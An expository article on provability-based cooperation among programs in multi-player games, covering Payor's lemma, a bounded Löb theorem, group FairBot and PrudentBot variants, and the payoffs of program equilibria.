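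With three players there are two ways to extend the idea. Under Critch's rule, betrayal is something that happens to the group as a whole: there is a proof that everyone cooperates, and someone defects. Each member cooperates if it can prove that this will not happen, and the six lines apply. Payor's construction for three players instead has each member ask about its own betrayal:

aᵢ ↔ □(□aᵢ → both of the others cooperate).

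Its proof removes one member at a time.

1. (□a₁ ∧ □a₃) → a₂, because proofs of a₁ and a₃ give member 2 a proof of its conditional.
2. □a₃ → □(□a₁ → a₂), from the first formula by necessitation, distributivity and internal necessitation.
3. □a₃ → a₁, because □a₃ and the second formula together give member 1 a proof of its conditional.
4. □a₃ → a₂, by the same steps with members 1 and 2 exchanged.
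5. □a₃ → (a₁ ∧ a₂), from the last two formulas. This is member 3's conditional, so member 3 finds a proof of it and cooperates.

PA has now proved a₃, so □a₃ holds and the other two also cooperate. This proof needs internal necessitation, which Critch's proof does not, and it gets longer as the group gets larger. Payor calls it "not the easiest thing to see".

### Does the proof describe a choice?

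Payor's main complaint is that the Löbian proof is a bad model of deciding to cooperate. Payor wants the programs to reason correctly about how their actions affect their opponents, see that mutual cooperation is possible, and choose it for that reason. In the Löbian proof, each program finds a proof that the other will cooperate, without considering what would happen under each of its own possible actions.

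Payor explains the alternative with two people, Alice and Bob. When Alice works out what Bob will do, she sees that it depends on what he concludes about her. She should then treat his conclusion as something she controls, since she decides whether to cooperate, and not follow the reasoning any further. The formula □a → b is meant to express this: if Alice cooperates in a way that Bob can verify, Bob cooperates. Payor first tried the simpler formula a → b, but it is true whenever Alice defects, so it doesn't show how Bob would have responded.

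The new formula has a milder form of the same problem. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* cautions that the arrow does not express real dependence. Against a CooperateBot, □a → b is true because b is true whatever Alice does. Her program therefore cooperates, although someone choosing on the basis of consequences would notice that she could defect without losing the bot's cooperation.

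Payor's lemma can be used to prove group defection as well as cooperation, just as Löb's theorem can among group CUPODs. If each member defects if and only if it can prove □N → N, where N is "everyone defects", the same six lines prove N. A commenter on *Comparing Payor & Löb* calls it harmful fatalism to bring about a bad outcome because one believes in it. The commenter reads a rule that acts on □X → X as expressing a judgement that X is worth bringing about, and in these programs the programmer makes that judgement.

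The same commenter compares Critch's rule to an assurance contract, in which people promise to pay for a project if enough others do. Signing such a contract is easier than donating unconditionally, and if everyone signs, the project goes ahead. The comparison fits the public goods game and gives a player a good reason to submit the program, but it does not show that the program itself weighs reasons for and against cooperating.

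Payor came to doubt that the new constructions were very different from the old ones. *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* ends with a proof of Löb's theorem by the same method. Suppose PA proves □A → A, and take a sentence X for which PA proves X ↔ □(X → A).

1. X → □X, by internal necessitation, because X is equivalent to a sentence that begins with □.
2. X → (□X → □A), by distributivity.
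3. X → A, from the first two formulas and □A → A.
4. □(X → A), by necessitation. This is X, so A follows.

The mechanism again uses both things that Payor's lemma avoids, an auxiliary sentence and internal necessitation. Payor wrote that it "really does echo Löb's theorem" and that the original explanation of why it was different had failed. A later note on the post says that these constructions seem better founded than the Löbian approach, but that Payor has no good account of why.

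*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* takes a similar position in its comments, that the lemma is attractive because it gives proofs one can follow like an algorithm, not because it represents choice correctly. This view came from an attempt to build a better PrudentBot. The new program would cooperate if it could prove both that its opponent cooperates given a proof that the new program cooperates, and that its opponent defects given a proof that the new program defects. FairBot ought to pass both tests, but PA cannot prove the second conditional about FairBot because it cannot prove that FairBot's search fails. The new program can therefore work out what follows from its cooperation but not from its defection, so it cannot compare the two.

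## Groups whose members can search only short proofs

The groups so far relied on searches of unlimited length. A real program has to stop searching at some point and act on what it has found. The bounded group FairBot therefore has a proof bound, the greatest length of proof, in characters, that it searches. Write □⟨k⟩X for the arithmetical sentence "X has a proof in PA of at most k characters". If member i has the bound kᵢ, its rule is

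aᵢ ↔ □⟨kᵢ⟩(all aⱼ with j other than i).

The member cooperates if it finds such a proof, and defects if it checks every string of up to kᵢ characters without finding one. In a group of two, this program is DUPOC. Like the unbounded program, it is unexploitable as long as PA is sound.

A small bound makes a program miss proofs that exist. Critch and colleagues give the example of CUPOD, which cooperates by default. With a bound of 10 characters, it cooperates with DefectBot because 10 characters are too few for a proof that DefectBot defects. With a bound of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it finds the proof and defects. Group FairBot defects by default, so a member whose bound is too small defects even if all the others would have cooperated with it.

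A proof contains the sentence it proves, so a member cannot find a proof if its length bound is shorter than that sentence. The sentence "all the others cooperate" has to identify the other programs. If this takes 2,000 characters, a member that can search only proofs of up to 1,000 characters defects.

When every member's proof search is bounded, PA can prove what any group does by checking every string of up to k characters, but that proof is far longer than k characters. The members need a much shorter one, and the eleven-step proof of Löb's theorem doesn't track proof lengths.

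### Löb's theorem with lengths

In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Andrew Critch recalls that several people expected bounded programs to cooperate as unbounded ones do. He had never seen a satisfactory proof and was a little suspicious, because claims that nobody writes up are sometimes false. He gave a proof in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), whose journal version is *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (2019).

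The theorem concerns a formula p[k] about a number k, such as "two DUPOCs with the bound k cooperate", and an increasing computable function f. Suppose PA proves that, for all k greater than some k₁,

□⟨f(k)⟩p[k] → p[k].

If f grows fast enough, there is a threshold k₂ such that PA proves p[k] for all k greater than k₂.

The parameter k makes the theorem useful to programs with limited searches. A single finite proof covers every k above the threshold. Writing a particular k into this general proof gives a proof for that k and adds only a constant multiple of lg k characters, where lg k is the base-2 logarithm, roughly the number of binary digits in k. The bound grows like k, so the proof fits within it once k is large enough.

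For two DUPOCs with the same bound, f(k) is k. Critch and colleagues choose f(k) = k/2 for CIMCIC, a program that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Adding a few lines to a proof that both players cooperate turns it into a proof of this conditional, and the unused half of the bound leaves room for those lines. They conclude that, with large enough bounds, CIMCIC cooperates with a copy of itself and with DUPOC.

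### What each step costs

Critch's proof follows the proof of Löb's theorem and keeps account of lengths. Three operations matter:

| Operation | Length of the new proof |
|---|---|
| Combining a proof of X → Y with a proof of X | The two lengths together, plus the line Y |
| Filling in a number K in a proof, N characters long, of "for all k, X[k]" | At most about 2N, plus a multiple of lg K |
| Proving that a proof of N characters exists | e(N) |

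The function e measures how much longer a proof becomes when PA has to check it line by line. Critch allows any increasing computable function. The growth condition on f is that, for every constant c, f(k) must eventually exceed e(c lg k).

The proof uses a self-referring sentence S[k] for each k, and a length g(k) between lg k and f(k). In the table, f and g stand for f(k) and g(k), and "small" means any length at most a constant multiple of lg k.

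| Step | PA proves, for all large k | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S[k] ↔ (□⟨g⟩S[k] → p[k]) | Construction of S[k] |
| 2 | □⟨small⟩(S[k] → (□⟨g⟩S[k] → p[k])) | Filling in k in one half of step 1 |
| 3 | □⟨g⟩S[k] → □⟨g + small⟩(□⟨g⟩S[k] → p[k]) | Combining |
| 4 | □⟨g⟩S[k] → □⟨e(g)⟩□⟨g⟩S[k] | Proving that a proof exists |
| 5 | □⟨g⟩S[k] → □⟨g + e(g) + small⟩p[k] | Combining, from steps 3 and 4 |
| 6 | □⟨g⟩S[k] → □⟨f⟩p[k] | f is greater than g + e(g) + small |
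| 7 | □⟨g⟩S[k] → p[k] | The theorem's premise |
| 8 | S[k] | Steps 1 and 7 |
| 9 | □⟨g⟩S[k] | Filling in k in the proof of step 8; g exceeds every small length |
| 10 | p[k] | Steps 7 and 9 |

Two of the steps restrict g. Step 9 requires g to grow faster than every multiple of lg k, and step 6 requires e(g) to stay below f. The growth condition guarantees that some g meets both requirements.

Without such a condition the theorem would be false. Let f(k) be a tiny fraction of lg k. Any proof of p[k] has to contain the number k, which takes more than f(k) characters to write. PA can prove this, so it proves that □⟨f(k)⟩p[k] is false and that the premise therefore holds, even if p[k] is "k differs from itself". Critch and colleagues restate the theorem for the case in which e is linear, and define the condition so that f need only exceed *some* multiple of lg k, but the example shows that f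 has to exceed every multiple.

Step 6 takes place inside PA, so PA must be able to prove that f eventually exceeds the other lengths. PA can prove this easily for f(k) = k or k/2, but for an unusual f it could be true and yet unprovable in PA. Levine calls this requirement "internal domination" and lists it among the things to establish for a specific proof system.

The published proof of the theorem had a gap. According to Levine, the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol found it in 2026 while checking a list of open problems, and proposed a repair. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis on July 28. Duclaux and colleagues have since proved a version with f(k) = k in Lean, for their extension of PA.

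Critch and colleagues had assumed that e is linear, so that checking a proof takes a fixed multiple of its length. Duclaux and colleagues instead prove that e can be a polynomial of degree 16. This is much worse than linear but good enough, because step 4 applies e to g and not to k. If g is the square of lg k, for example, e(g) is about the 32nd power of lg k, and k eventually outgrows every power of its logarithm.

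### Two agents with different bounds

People who write their programs independently will probably choose different bounds, and a very large bound is a problem for the other player. If one program's bound is a number with 2,000 digits, an opponent that searches only proofs of up to 1,000 characters may be unable to write that program's code in a proof.

Critch's solution is to let a program search longer proofs when its opponent's code is longer. Let G be a nonnegative increasing function. An agent with parameter k is G-fair if PA proves that the agent cooperates whenever there is a proof of at most k + G(length of the opponent's code) characters that its opponent cooperates with it. G-fairness restricts only what an agent does when there is such a proof, so CooperateBot is G-fair, as is a FairBot that searches all proofs up to this length.

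Under Critch's theorem on robust cooperation, if two agents are G-fair and G grows fast enough, there is a threshold r such that they cooperate whenever both their parameters exceed r. The agents do not have to be copies of each other or have equal parameters.

The proof reduces the two parameters to one. For agents A and B, let p[k] be the sentence "for all m and n greater than k, A with parameter m and B with parameter n cooperate". If p[k] has a proof of f(k) characters, filling in m gives a proof of about 2f(k) characters, and filling in n gives one of about 4f(k). If f(k) is a small enough fraction of k, both agents can find this last proof, and so they cooperate. A proof of p[k] in f(k) characters therefore implies p[k], which is the condition the bounded theorem requires.

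### From two agents to a whole group

Critch's theorem covers two agents, and there seems to be no published version for three or more, but his argument extends to n members. Let member i cooperate whenever there is a proof, at most kᵢ + G(Lᵢ) characters long, that all the others cooperate. Here Lᵢ is the total length of the others' code. The programs are fixed except for their bounds.

Let p[k] be "if all n bounds are greater than k, everyone cooperates", and let f(k) = k/4. The following argument can be carried out in PA.

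1. Suppose p[k] has a proof of at most k/4 characters, and take any group whose bounds all exceed k.
2. Filling in all n bounds at once gives a proof that everyone in this group cooperates. It has at most about k/2 characters, plus a multiple of lg k₁ + ... + lg kₙ.
3. Removing member i from the conclusion adds one more line. The result is the proof that member i needs.
4. The first k/2 characters take up at most half of kᵢ. If k is large, the other half has room for the constants and the multiple of lg kᵢ.
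5. The logarithms of the other members' bounds fit into G(Lᵢ). Each of the others' programs contains its own bound as a number, so Lᵢ grows at least in proportion to these logarithms. It is enough for G to outgrow every multiple of the length.
6. Every member therefore has the proof it needs, and everyone cooperates.

This gives □⟨k/4⟩p[k] → p[k] for all large k. By the bounded theorem, PA proves p[k] for all k above some threshold. Since PA is sound, every group whose bounds all exceed that threshold cooperates.

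The second step fills in all the bounds at once to avoid doubling the length repeatedly. If each bound took a separate step and every step doubled the length, as in the two-agent proof, the final length would be about 2ⁿ times the original. The argument would still work, but f(k) would have to be less than k/2ⁿ, so the resulting threshold could be larger by a similar factor.

The doubling comes from the estimate, not the proofs. Each step that fills in a number adds one line, and the estimate allows that line to be as long as the whole proof so far. The line is actually only the sentence "everyone cooperates" with the numbers written in. Even filling in the bounds one after another adds only n lines of about that length.

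The sentence itself does grow with the group, because it has to name every program. Each aᵢ concerns what program i does when it receives the code of all the others, so written out in full it contains n programs, and the conjunction of all n sentences contains n². PA can avoid the repetition by stating the list of programs once, followed by "each program on the list cooperates when it receives the rest". For programs of 1,000 characters the lengths are roughly:

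| Members | Code listed once | Code repeated in every sentence | Factor from repeated doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3,000 | 9,000 | 8 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,024 |
| 50 | 50,000 | 2,500,000 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |

If the members differ only in their bounds, the list can be even shorter, with just one program and n numbers. With fifty unrelated programs, each member's bound has to allow for tens of thousands of characters before any reasoning begins. The allowance G(Lᵢ) also helps, because it grows with the amount of code the member has to read.

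### The weakest prover

In p[k], k is a lower limit on all the bounds, so the smallest bound in the group determines whether the theorem applies. Suppose members 1 and 2 of the public goods game can search proofs of up to a billion characters, but member 3 stops at 100 and has no extra allowance for long code. Member 3 can't find any proof about the other two, so it keeps its unit. This makes it an unprovable member, so members 1 and 2 also keep their units.

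Larger bounds for members 1 and 2 would not change this. They may already be able to prove that member 3 would contribute if it searched further, but member 3 acts only on proofs it finds itself. Its designer can fix this by raising member 3's own bound.

The theorem does not determine whether a group cooperates at bounds just below the threshold. A group may cooperate at one such bound and defect at a slightly larger one, because changing a bound changes the programs, and therefore the sentences that the members have to prove.

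Duclaux and colleagues show that a threshold exists for two DUPOCs, but nobody has calculated it for a realistic proof system. The degree of e gives some idea of how large k might have to be for the proof to work. If e(N) is N¹⁶ and every other constant is 1, step 6 requires k to exceed at least the 16th power of lg k, which it does only from about k = 3.5 × 10³² on. If e(N) were N, k would only have to exceed lg k, which it always does. The large number comes from this method of proof, and two actual programs might cooperate with far smaller bounds.

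Levine poses a general open problem: given a proof of □P → P with k symbols, how many symbols can the shortest proof of P require? Levine writes that a polynomial answer with explicit constants would turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget". The result of Duclaux and colleagues should give a polynomial of degree 16, but without the constants, if used for the step that adds the most length to the ordinary proof of Löb's theorem. Levine also suggests starting with an experiment that runs two specific programs that search for proofs in a weak system and records the smallest bound at which they cooperate. It is also an open question whether this bound grows only polynomially with the length of the programs.

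Critch and colleagues list three related problems. One is to find a version of provability logic that tracks proof lengths for every □. Another is to use that logic to extend Barasz and Herreshoff's program, which computes the outcomes of matches between unbounded agents, so that it also reports how long a proof each search needs. The third is to make two DUPOCs run and cooperate on an ordinary computer, which they conjecture is possible with a search guided by heuristics. None of their ten open problems concerns a game with three or more players.

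A larger bound can't always replace a stronger axiom. A bounded PrudentBot can't use PA+1 when it checks how its opponent treats DefectBot, so it must fit that proof within its own bound. Critch and colleagues asked whether such a program exists, and Duclaux and colleagues constructed one. With large equal bounds, it cooperates with DUPOC and with its own copy if PA can prove within about k characters that searches of length k fail in the relevant cases. If these proofs are too long, it defects against both. The outcome depends on the same unsolved problem about short consistency proofs as the outcome of DUPOC's match with CupodTrollBot.

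### Payor's lemma with lengths

Step 4 of the bounded theorem, which proves that a proof exists, adds much of the proof's length. Payor's lemma has no such step for a proof that is only assumed to exist, so a reader of Critch's 2023 post asked what the lemma meant for bounded programs. Critch conjectured that if there is a short proof that X is equivalent to "there is a long proof that if X has a short proof, X is true", then X has a proof of medium length. He said he had not yet written out the calculations precisely.

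For a group, the calculation is short. Give the rule two bounds, k for the member's search and m for the proof mentioned inside the conditional:

aᵢ ↔ □⟨k⟩(□⟨m⟩E → E).

| Line | PA proves | Lengths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | E → (□⟨m⟩E → E) | A few lines of logic |
| 2 | □⟨m⟩E → □⟨m + c⟩(□⟨m⟩E → E) | c covers line 1 and the combining |
| 3 | □⟨k⟩(□⟨m⟩E → E) → E | The members' code |
| 4 | □⟨m⟩E → E | Requires k to be at least m + c |

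Line 4, whose proof has length ℓ, is the conditional that every member is trying to prove. If k is also at least ℓ, every member finds the proof and cooperates. Both c and ℓ grow with the total length of the programs but only logarithmically with m and k, so it is easy to choose bounds that meet both conditions. In the unbounded version, PA next proves that line 4 has a proof. The members don't need this step, because they find the proof themselves. If PA is to prove E as well, it doesn't have to show that every proof of a given length can be checked. It only has to check one known proof of length ℓ, which takes a proof of length e(ℓ).

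These conditions make the members cooperate, but don't protect them from a DefectBot. In a group with a DefectBot, E is false, so the conditional amounts to "E has no proof of at most m characters". PA can prove this for a finite m, so Payor's defence of the unbounded rule doesn't apply. If k is so much larger than m that such a proof fits, members following the rule contribute even though the DefectBot doesn't. If k is only slightly larger than m, whether the proof fits depends on the same unsolved problem as the bounded PrudentBot does.

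The ten-step proof shows how to make the rule safe. Suppose a member finds a proof of □⟨m⟩E → E with at most k characters. Choose g slightly larger than k. If m is at least g + e(g) plus a small allowance, the same ten steps lead from this conditional to E, so everyone cooperates. But m must then be much larger than k, while the short proof of cooperation works only if k is larger than m. Groups with such a large m still cooperate when k is large enough, but the proof that they do uses the bounded Löb theorem.

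Payor's sketch for two players, from the same discussion, suggests a way around this conflict. At each increasing length i up to its bound k, the program looks for a proof of at most i characters of this statement: if there is a proof of at most i + C characters that the program cooperates, then its opponent cooperates. The program cooperates as soon as it finds such a proof. Payor reasons that once the program has found a proof of length i, proving that it cooperates takes only a constant number C of further steps. The "if" part is then true, so the opponent cooperates.

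Payor claimed, without a written proof, that two such programs cooperate if both bounds are large enough and defect otherwise. The proof lengths support the first half of the claim. Suppose the first program has reached length i and there is a proof of i + C characters that it cooperates. A few more lines turn this into a proof of the conditional that its opponent is searching for. If the opponent's bound is somewhat greater than i + C, it finds that proof and cooperates. This reasoning is a proof of the first program's conditional, and its length grows only with the programs' code and the logarithms of the bounds. The first program therefore finds it at some fairly small i, and the second does the same. The assumed proof is always longer than the one a program has just found, as safety requires, but much shorter than the opponent's bound.

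Adding only a constant C is probably too optimistic if length means characters in a PA proof. To prove that the program cooperates, PA has to check the proof that the program found, and with the known methods this takes e(i) characters, where e(i) is at best a multiple of i. Replacing i + C with e(i) + C makes the program safe again. Two such programs still cooperate, but they need larger bounds. Payor also thought the rule cuts off the opponent's reasoning "rather aggressively", because it assumes in every context that the opponent finds a proof of cooperation. Payor expected a weaker assumption to allow more cooperation.

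The same device works for a group if, at each length i, every member looks for a proof of □⟨h(i)⟩E → E, where h(i) is slightly more than i + e(i). A proof of E with j characters gives all the members what they need to cooperate in j + c characters, so PA proves □⟨j⟩E → E as long as j + c is no greater than the smallest bound. If that proof has length ℓ, the members find it when their searches reach ℓ, where they are looking for the case j = h(ℓ). Everyone therefore cooperates if the smallest bound is at least h(ℓ) + c, however large the other bounds are.

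## What the designers of the programs gain or lose

Group FairBot does not use the payoffs to choose its action, but its designer cares about them. A designer has reason to submit group FairBot only if no other program would get a higher payoff. Limiting the proof searches does not change this comparison if the limits are large enough, so we can again assume that searches are unlimited.

### Changing one program out of three

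Suppose that players 1 and 2 submit group FairBots. Player 3 may submit any program, but there are only three possible results.

| Player 3's program | What the two FairBots do | Payoff to player 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributes, and PA proves that it does | Contribute | 2 |
| Contributes, but PA does not prove it | Keep | 2/3 |
| Keeps its unit | Keep | 1 |

If PA proves that player 3's program contributes, each FairBot needs only a proof that the other FairBot contributes, and both proofs exist by Löb's theorem. If PA doesn't prove it, the FairBots keep their units. Player 3 can therefore earn at most 2, which a third group FairBot also earns, so player 3 gains nothing by submitting a different program. The same is true of players 1 and 2, so three group FairBots are a program equilibrium.

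Player 3 would earn 7/3 with a program that keeps its unit even though PA proves it contributes, but no such program exists if PA is sound. Randomizing doesn't help either. If a program contributes with a probability p below 1, the FairBots find no proof that it contributes, and its expected payoff is 1 − p/3. The conclusion is the same in a group of n, where a player earns 2 if everyone contributes, 2/n if only that player contributes, and 1 if nobody does.

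*Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* gives a general construction in which programs play an equilibrium of the original game when they find no proof, and proves that it is stable for the same reason. A player who deviates alone faces opponents who play that equilibrium, and can do no better against them than by playing it too. Group FairBot is the case in which the agreed outcome is that everyone contributes and the fallback equilibrium is that everyone keeps.

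These arguments cover changes to only one program at a time. They do not show whether several designers could gain by changing their programs together, or what full range of payoffs such programs can stabilise. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* says this range is narrower than Tennenholtz's in games with many players.

### Choosing without knowing the other programs

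A designer can use an equilibrium to decide what to submit only if the designer knows what the others will submit. The next table gives the payoff of each of three simple programs against every pair that the other two players could choose from the same three.

| The other two programs | Group FairBot earns | DefectBot earns | CooperateBot earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two FairBots | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| FairBot and CooperateBot | 2 | 5/3 | 2 |
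| Two CooperateBots | 2 | 7/3 | 2 |
| FairBot and DefectBot | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| CooperateBot and DefectBot | 5/3 | 5/3 | 4/3 |
| Two DefectBots | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |

Group FairBot never earns less than CooperateBot here. It earns less than DefectBot only against two CooperateBots, where DefectBot gets 7/3 and group FairBot gets 2. Group FairBot is therefore not a dominant choice, because a dominant choice does at least as well as any alternative whatever the other designers submit.

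How much this matters depends on how common CooperateBots are. Suppose each of the other players independently submits a FairBot with probability f, a CooperateBot with probability c, and otherwise a DefectBot. Group FairBot's expected advantage over DefectBot is

f² + 2fc/3 − c²/3 = (3f − c)(f + c)/3.

This is positive whenever f is more than a third of c. DefectBots don't affect the comparison, because both programs earn the same in any group that contains one. A designer who expects at least one FairBot for every two CooperateBots should therefore prefer group FairBot to DefectBot.

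The table also shows a weakness of the cooperative equilibrium. A designer who faces two FairBots can switch to CooperateBot without losing anything. If a second designer does the same, the third can earn 7/3 by switching to DefectBot. In a larger group, a mixture of FairBots and CooperateBots is an equilibrium if and only if at least half the members are FairBots. If F of the n members are FairBots and one of their designers switches to DefectBot, the other FairBots keep their units and the n − F CooperateBots still contribute. That designer gets 1 + 2(n − F)/n, which exceeds 2 exactly when F is less than half of n.

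### Several equilibria

Three DefectBots are a program equilibrium in which everyone earns 1, and so are three group CUPODs. Löb's theorem gives any two group CUPODs proofs about each other, so they defect whatever the third program does, and the third player can do no better than keep its unit. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* shows that unconditional programs preserve the equilibria of the original game for any number of players, even if the players randomize.

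In his interview with Filan, Oesterheld says that researchers usually look for good equilibria, although the definition of program equilibrium doesn't require them to be good.

Moving from the bad equilibrium to the good one is easier than in the original game, where a player who contributes while the others don't loses 1/3. A designer who replaces a DefectBot with a group FairBot still earns 1, so each of the three can switch without waiting for the others. Nobody gains until all three have switched, and then everyone earns 2.

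Critch and colleagues make a broader argument for revealing programs. Any equilibrium of a game played once assumes that each player has somehow learned what the others will do. If they learned this through discussion, they could have used that discussion to reveal commitments and reach a better outcome. The argument is plausible for institutions that can inspect one another, but people can also learn what to expect from custom or past play, which reveals much less than source code does.

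### PrudentBot and unconditional cooperators

Group FairBot forgoes 1/3 against CooperateBots, and FairBot has a corresponding loss in the two-player game. The 2014 paper's PrudentBot avoids the two-player loss. In Oesterheld's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, FairBot earns three dollars against CooperateBot and PrudentBot earns four. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove in PA that its opponent cooperates with it and prove in PA+1 that its opponent defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot meets the first condition but not the second, so PrudentBot defects against it.

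The second test uses PA+1 so that FairBot can pass it, since PA cannot prove that FairBot's search fails against DefectBot. PrudentBot also defects against DefectBot because a search in PA fails. If both tests used PA+1, proving that this search fails would require the consistency of PA+1, and LaVictoire and colleagues note that PrudentBot would then not cooperate with a copy of itself. The second test can safely use a system stronger than PA+1, which lets PrudentBot cooperate with more programs. With PA+2, for example, it cooperates with the □□o program.

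No program can do the same by looking only at how its opponent treats it. LaVictoire and his co-authors prove that if such a program provably cooperates with FairBot, it also cooperates with CooperateBot. This is because FairBot's cooperation is then provable, like CooperateBot's, and provable sentences are interchangeable inside a box. The proof extends to groups of three. If a program looks only at what the other two do in the actual group, and PA proves that it contributes alongside two FairBots, it also contributes alongside two CooperateBots. To distinguish FairBots from CooperateBots, it has to consider a group with different members.

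LaVictoire and colleagues defend defecting against CooperateBots, programs that always cooperate, though it may seem unkind. They argue that many things behave like CooperateBots without being anyone's partner. A cold virus, for example, could mutate into a more dangerous form but almost certainly won't, which can be described as cooperating with the person who has the cold. Nobody would feel obliged to return the favour by spreading the virus.

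Oesterheld doubts that exploiting a CooperateBot is always wise when a strategic opponent has submitted it. The opponent might choose at random from a series of programs that starts with CooperateBot, in which each later program cooperates only with those that cooperate with the program before it. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, so the second program defects against PrudentBot, which defects in return, and so on along the series. FairBot cooperates with all of them. With Oesterheld's payoffs, PrudentBot gets four dollars from CooperateBot and one from each of the others, while FairBot always gets three. PrudentBot therefore does better only if the opponent chooses CooperateBot more than two thirds of the time.

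Filan replies that in actual tournaments some people write bad programs. Oesterheld agrees that it would make sense to exploit these programs there, and guesses that perhaps 30% of entries would do nothing useful. His advice depends on who wrote the opposing program, which its source code may not reveal.

### Two versions for a group

The 2014 paper defines PrudentBot only for two players. For larger games, *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* lets a program test what another member would do if a simpler program took the first program's place. This suggests a group version of PrudentBot, though none seems to have been published. It would contribute if PA proves that all the others contribute and PA+1 proves that they would respond suitably to a DefectBot in its place.

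"Suitably" can mean two things when there is more than one other member. Either *at least one* of the others must keep its unit, or *all* of them must. With two players the versions coincide. Applying the definitions to groups of three gives these results:

| The other two programs | "At least one" version | "All" version |
|---|---|---|
| Two FairBots | Contributes, earns 2 | Contributes, earns 2 |
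| FairBot and CooperateBot | Contributes, earns 2 | Keeps, earns 5/3 |
| Two CooperateBots | Keeps, earns 7/3 | Keeps, earns 7/3 |
| Two DefectBots | Keeps, earns 1 | Keeps, earns 1 |

The versions differ only in the group with one FairBot and one CooperateBot. PA+1 proves that if a DefectBot replaced the PrudentBot there, the FairBot would keep its unit and the CooperateBot would still contribute.

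Under "at least one", the FairBot's response is enough to pass the test. PA can verify that PA+1 has the necessary proof, so PA can also prove that PrudentBot will contribute if there is a proof that the other two do. The group proof requires this condition of each member. All three therefore contribute and earn 2 each.

Under the "all" version, the CooperateBot fails the test, so the PrudentBot keeps its unit. PA is sound, so it doesn't prove the false statement that the PrudentBot contributes, and the FairBot keeps its unit too. The CooperateBot contributes alone and gets 2/3, while the other two get 5/3 each. The stricter PrudentBot takes advantage of the CooperateBot but loses the FairBot's contribution, so its designer gets 1/3 of a unit less than under the "at least one" version.

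If a DefectBot replaced the PrudentBot in a group with two CooperateBots, no program's action would change. Both versions of PrudentBot keep their units and earn 7/3, while each CooperateBot gets 4/3. The milder version can therefore still exploit unconditional cooperators when no conditional cooperator would respond.

Three PrudentBots of either version all contribute, as does any mixture of PrudentBots and group FairBots. All these combinations are program equilibria, because each designer faces two programs that contribute only if they prove that everyone does. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* gives the two-player counterpart, in which FairBot and PrudentBot are each a best response to themselves and to each other.

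The strict version does have the advantage of discouraging the gradual switch to CooperateBots that threatens a group of FairBots, because the first designer to switch gets 2/3 instead of 2 when facing two strict PrudentBots. Under the milder version, one designer can switch without losing anything, but a second would drop from 2 to 4/3. Critch and colleagues suggest that PrudentBots could drive CooperateBots out of a population and so make it harder for DefectBots to survive. Both versions could have this effect in groups of three, but the strict one lowers its own designers' payoffs whenever a lone CooperateBot is present.

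In larger groups neither version suits a designer who cares only about payoffs. Take ten players and the same doubled pool:

- A PrudentBot of the "at least one" version, in a group with one FairBot and eight CooperateBots, contributes and earns 2. If it had kept its unit, only the FairBot would have stopped contributing, and it would have earned 2.6.
- A PrudentBot of the "all" version, in a group with eight FairBots and one CooperateBot, keeps its unit. The FairBots then do the same, and it earns 1.2 instead of 2.

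A better test counts how many of the others would stop contributing. If m of them would, keeping earns 1 + 2(n − 1 − m)/n, which is no more than 2 if m is at least n/2 − 1. This threshold is four for a group of ten. For a group of three it is one half, which rounds up to one, so "at least one" happens to be the right test there.

### A DefectBot is not the same as one's own defection

Oesterheld calls PrudentBot's test "hacky", and Filan says that it checks the wrong hypothetical. A designer cares whether the others would still contribute if the designer's own program kept its unit, but PrudentBot tests how they would treat a different program, DefectBot.

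The two questions can have different answers in a group. Suppose that player 1 submits a PrudentBot of the "at least one" version, player 2 a CooperateBot, and player 3 a program that contributes unless it finds DefectBot's exact text among the other programs. Player 3's program would keep its unit if a DefectBot took player 1's place, so it passes the PrudentBot's test. The PrudentBot therefore contributes, and everyone earns 2. But player 1 could have earned 7/3 by submitting a program that keeps its unit and has a different text from DefectBot's, because the other two programs would still have contributed.

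A commenter on *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* proposes a replacement called SharkBot, which would exploit opponents whose behaviour doesn't change when SharkBot provably defects. Another commenter warns that translating the idea into provability logic runs into the familiar difficulty of proving that a search fails. Filan suggests a program that defects if it can prove "if I defect, my opponent cooperates". Oesterheld finds this more principled than PrudentBot's test but sees a similar obstacle, because a program that meets its own copy may be unable to prove that the copy will fail to find a reason to defect.

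### Why no program is best against all others

Improving the test cannot produce a program that is best in every match, because for any program X, someone can write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. LaVictoire and his co-authors asked whether this problem disappears if all players must use modal agents, a class of programs that act on provable facts about what their opponents do and cannot single out a program by its text.

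Other programs can single out a program by its behaviour. If two modal agents behave differently against some modal agent, another modal agent cooperates with one of them and defects against the other. For example, a program could cooperate only if it proves that its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot. FairBot does cooperate with CooperateBot, so it earns three dollars against this program, while PrudentBot does not and earns one. PrudentBot therefore does not dominate FairBot if dominance means doing at least as well against every opponent, although *Modal combat* says that it does.

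TrollBot, one of the examples in the 2014 paper, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with DefectBot, so the opponent must be exploitable to get TrollBot's cooperation. A TrollBot can have a similar effect in a group of three. Suppose player 2 submits a group FairBot, and player 3 submits a TrollBot that contributes if it can prove that player 1's program would contribute with a DefectBot in the TrollBot's place.

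| Player 1's program | Payoff with a FairBot and the TrollBot | Payoff with a FairBot and a DefectBot |
|---|---|---|
| Group FairBot | 1 | 1 |
| CooperateBot | 2 | 2/3 |

The highest possible payoff in the middle column is 2, and a program can earn it only if it would contribute alongside a FairBot and a DefectBot. But contributing in that group earns 2/3, while keeping would earn 1, so no program can be best in both groups. The TrollBot's response to player 1's program also determines whether player 2 earns 1 or 2.

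JustBot cooperates when it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with FairBot. A program that compares source code can exploit JustBot by cooperating only with FairBot. No modal agent can do this, because modal agents respond only to behaviour and JustBot behaves exactly like FairBot. Restricting the programs to modal agents therefore rules out the best reply to JustBot.

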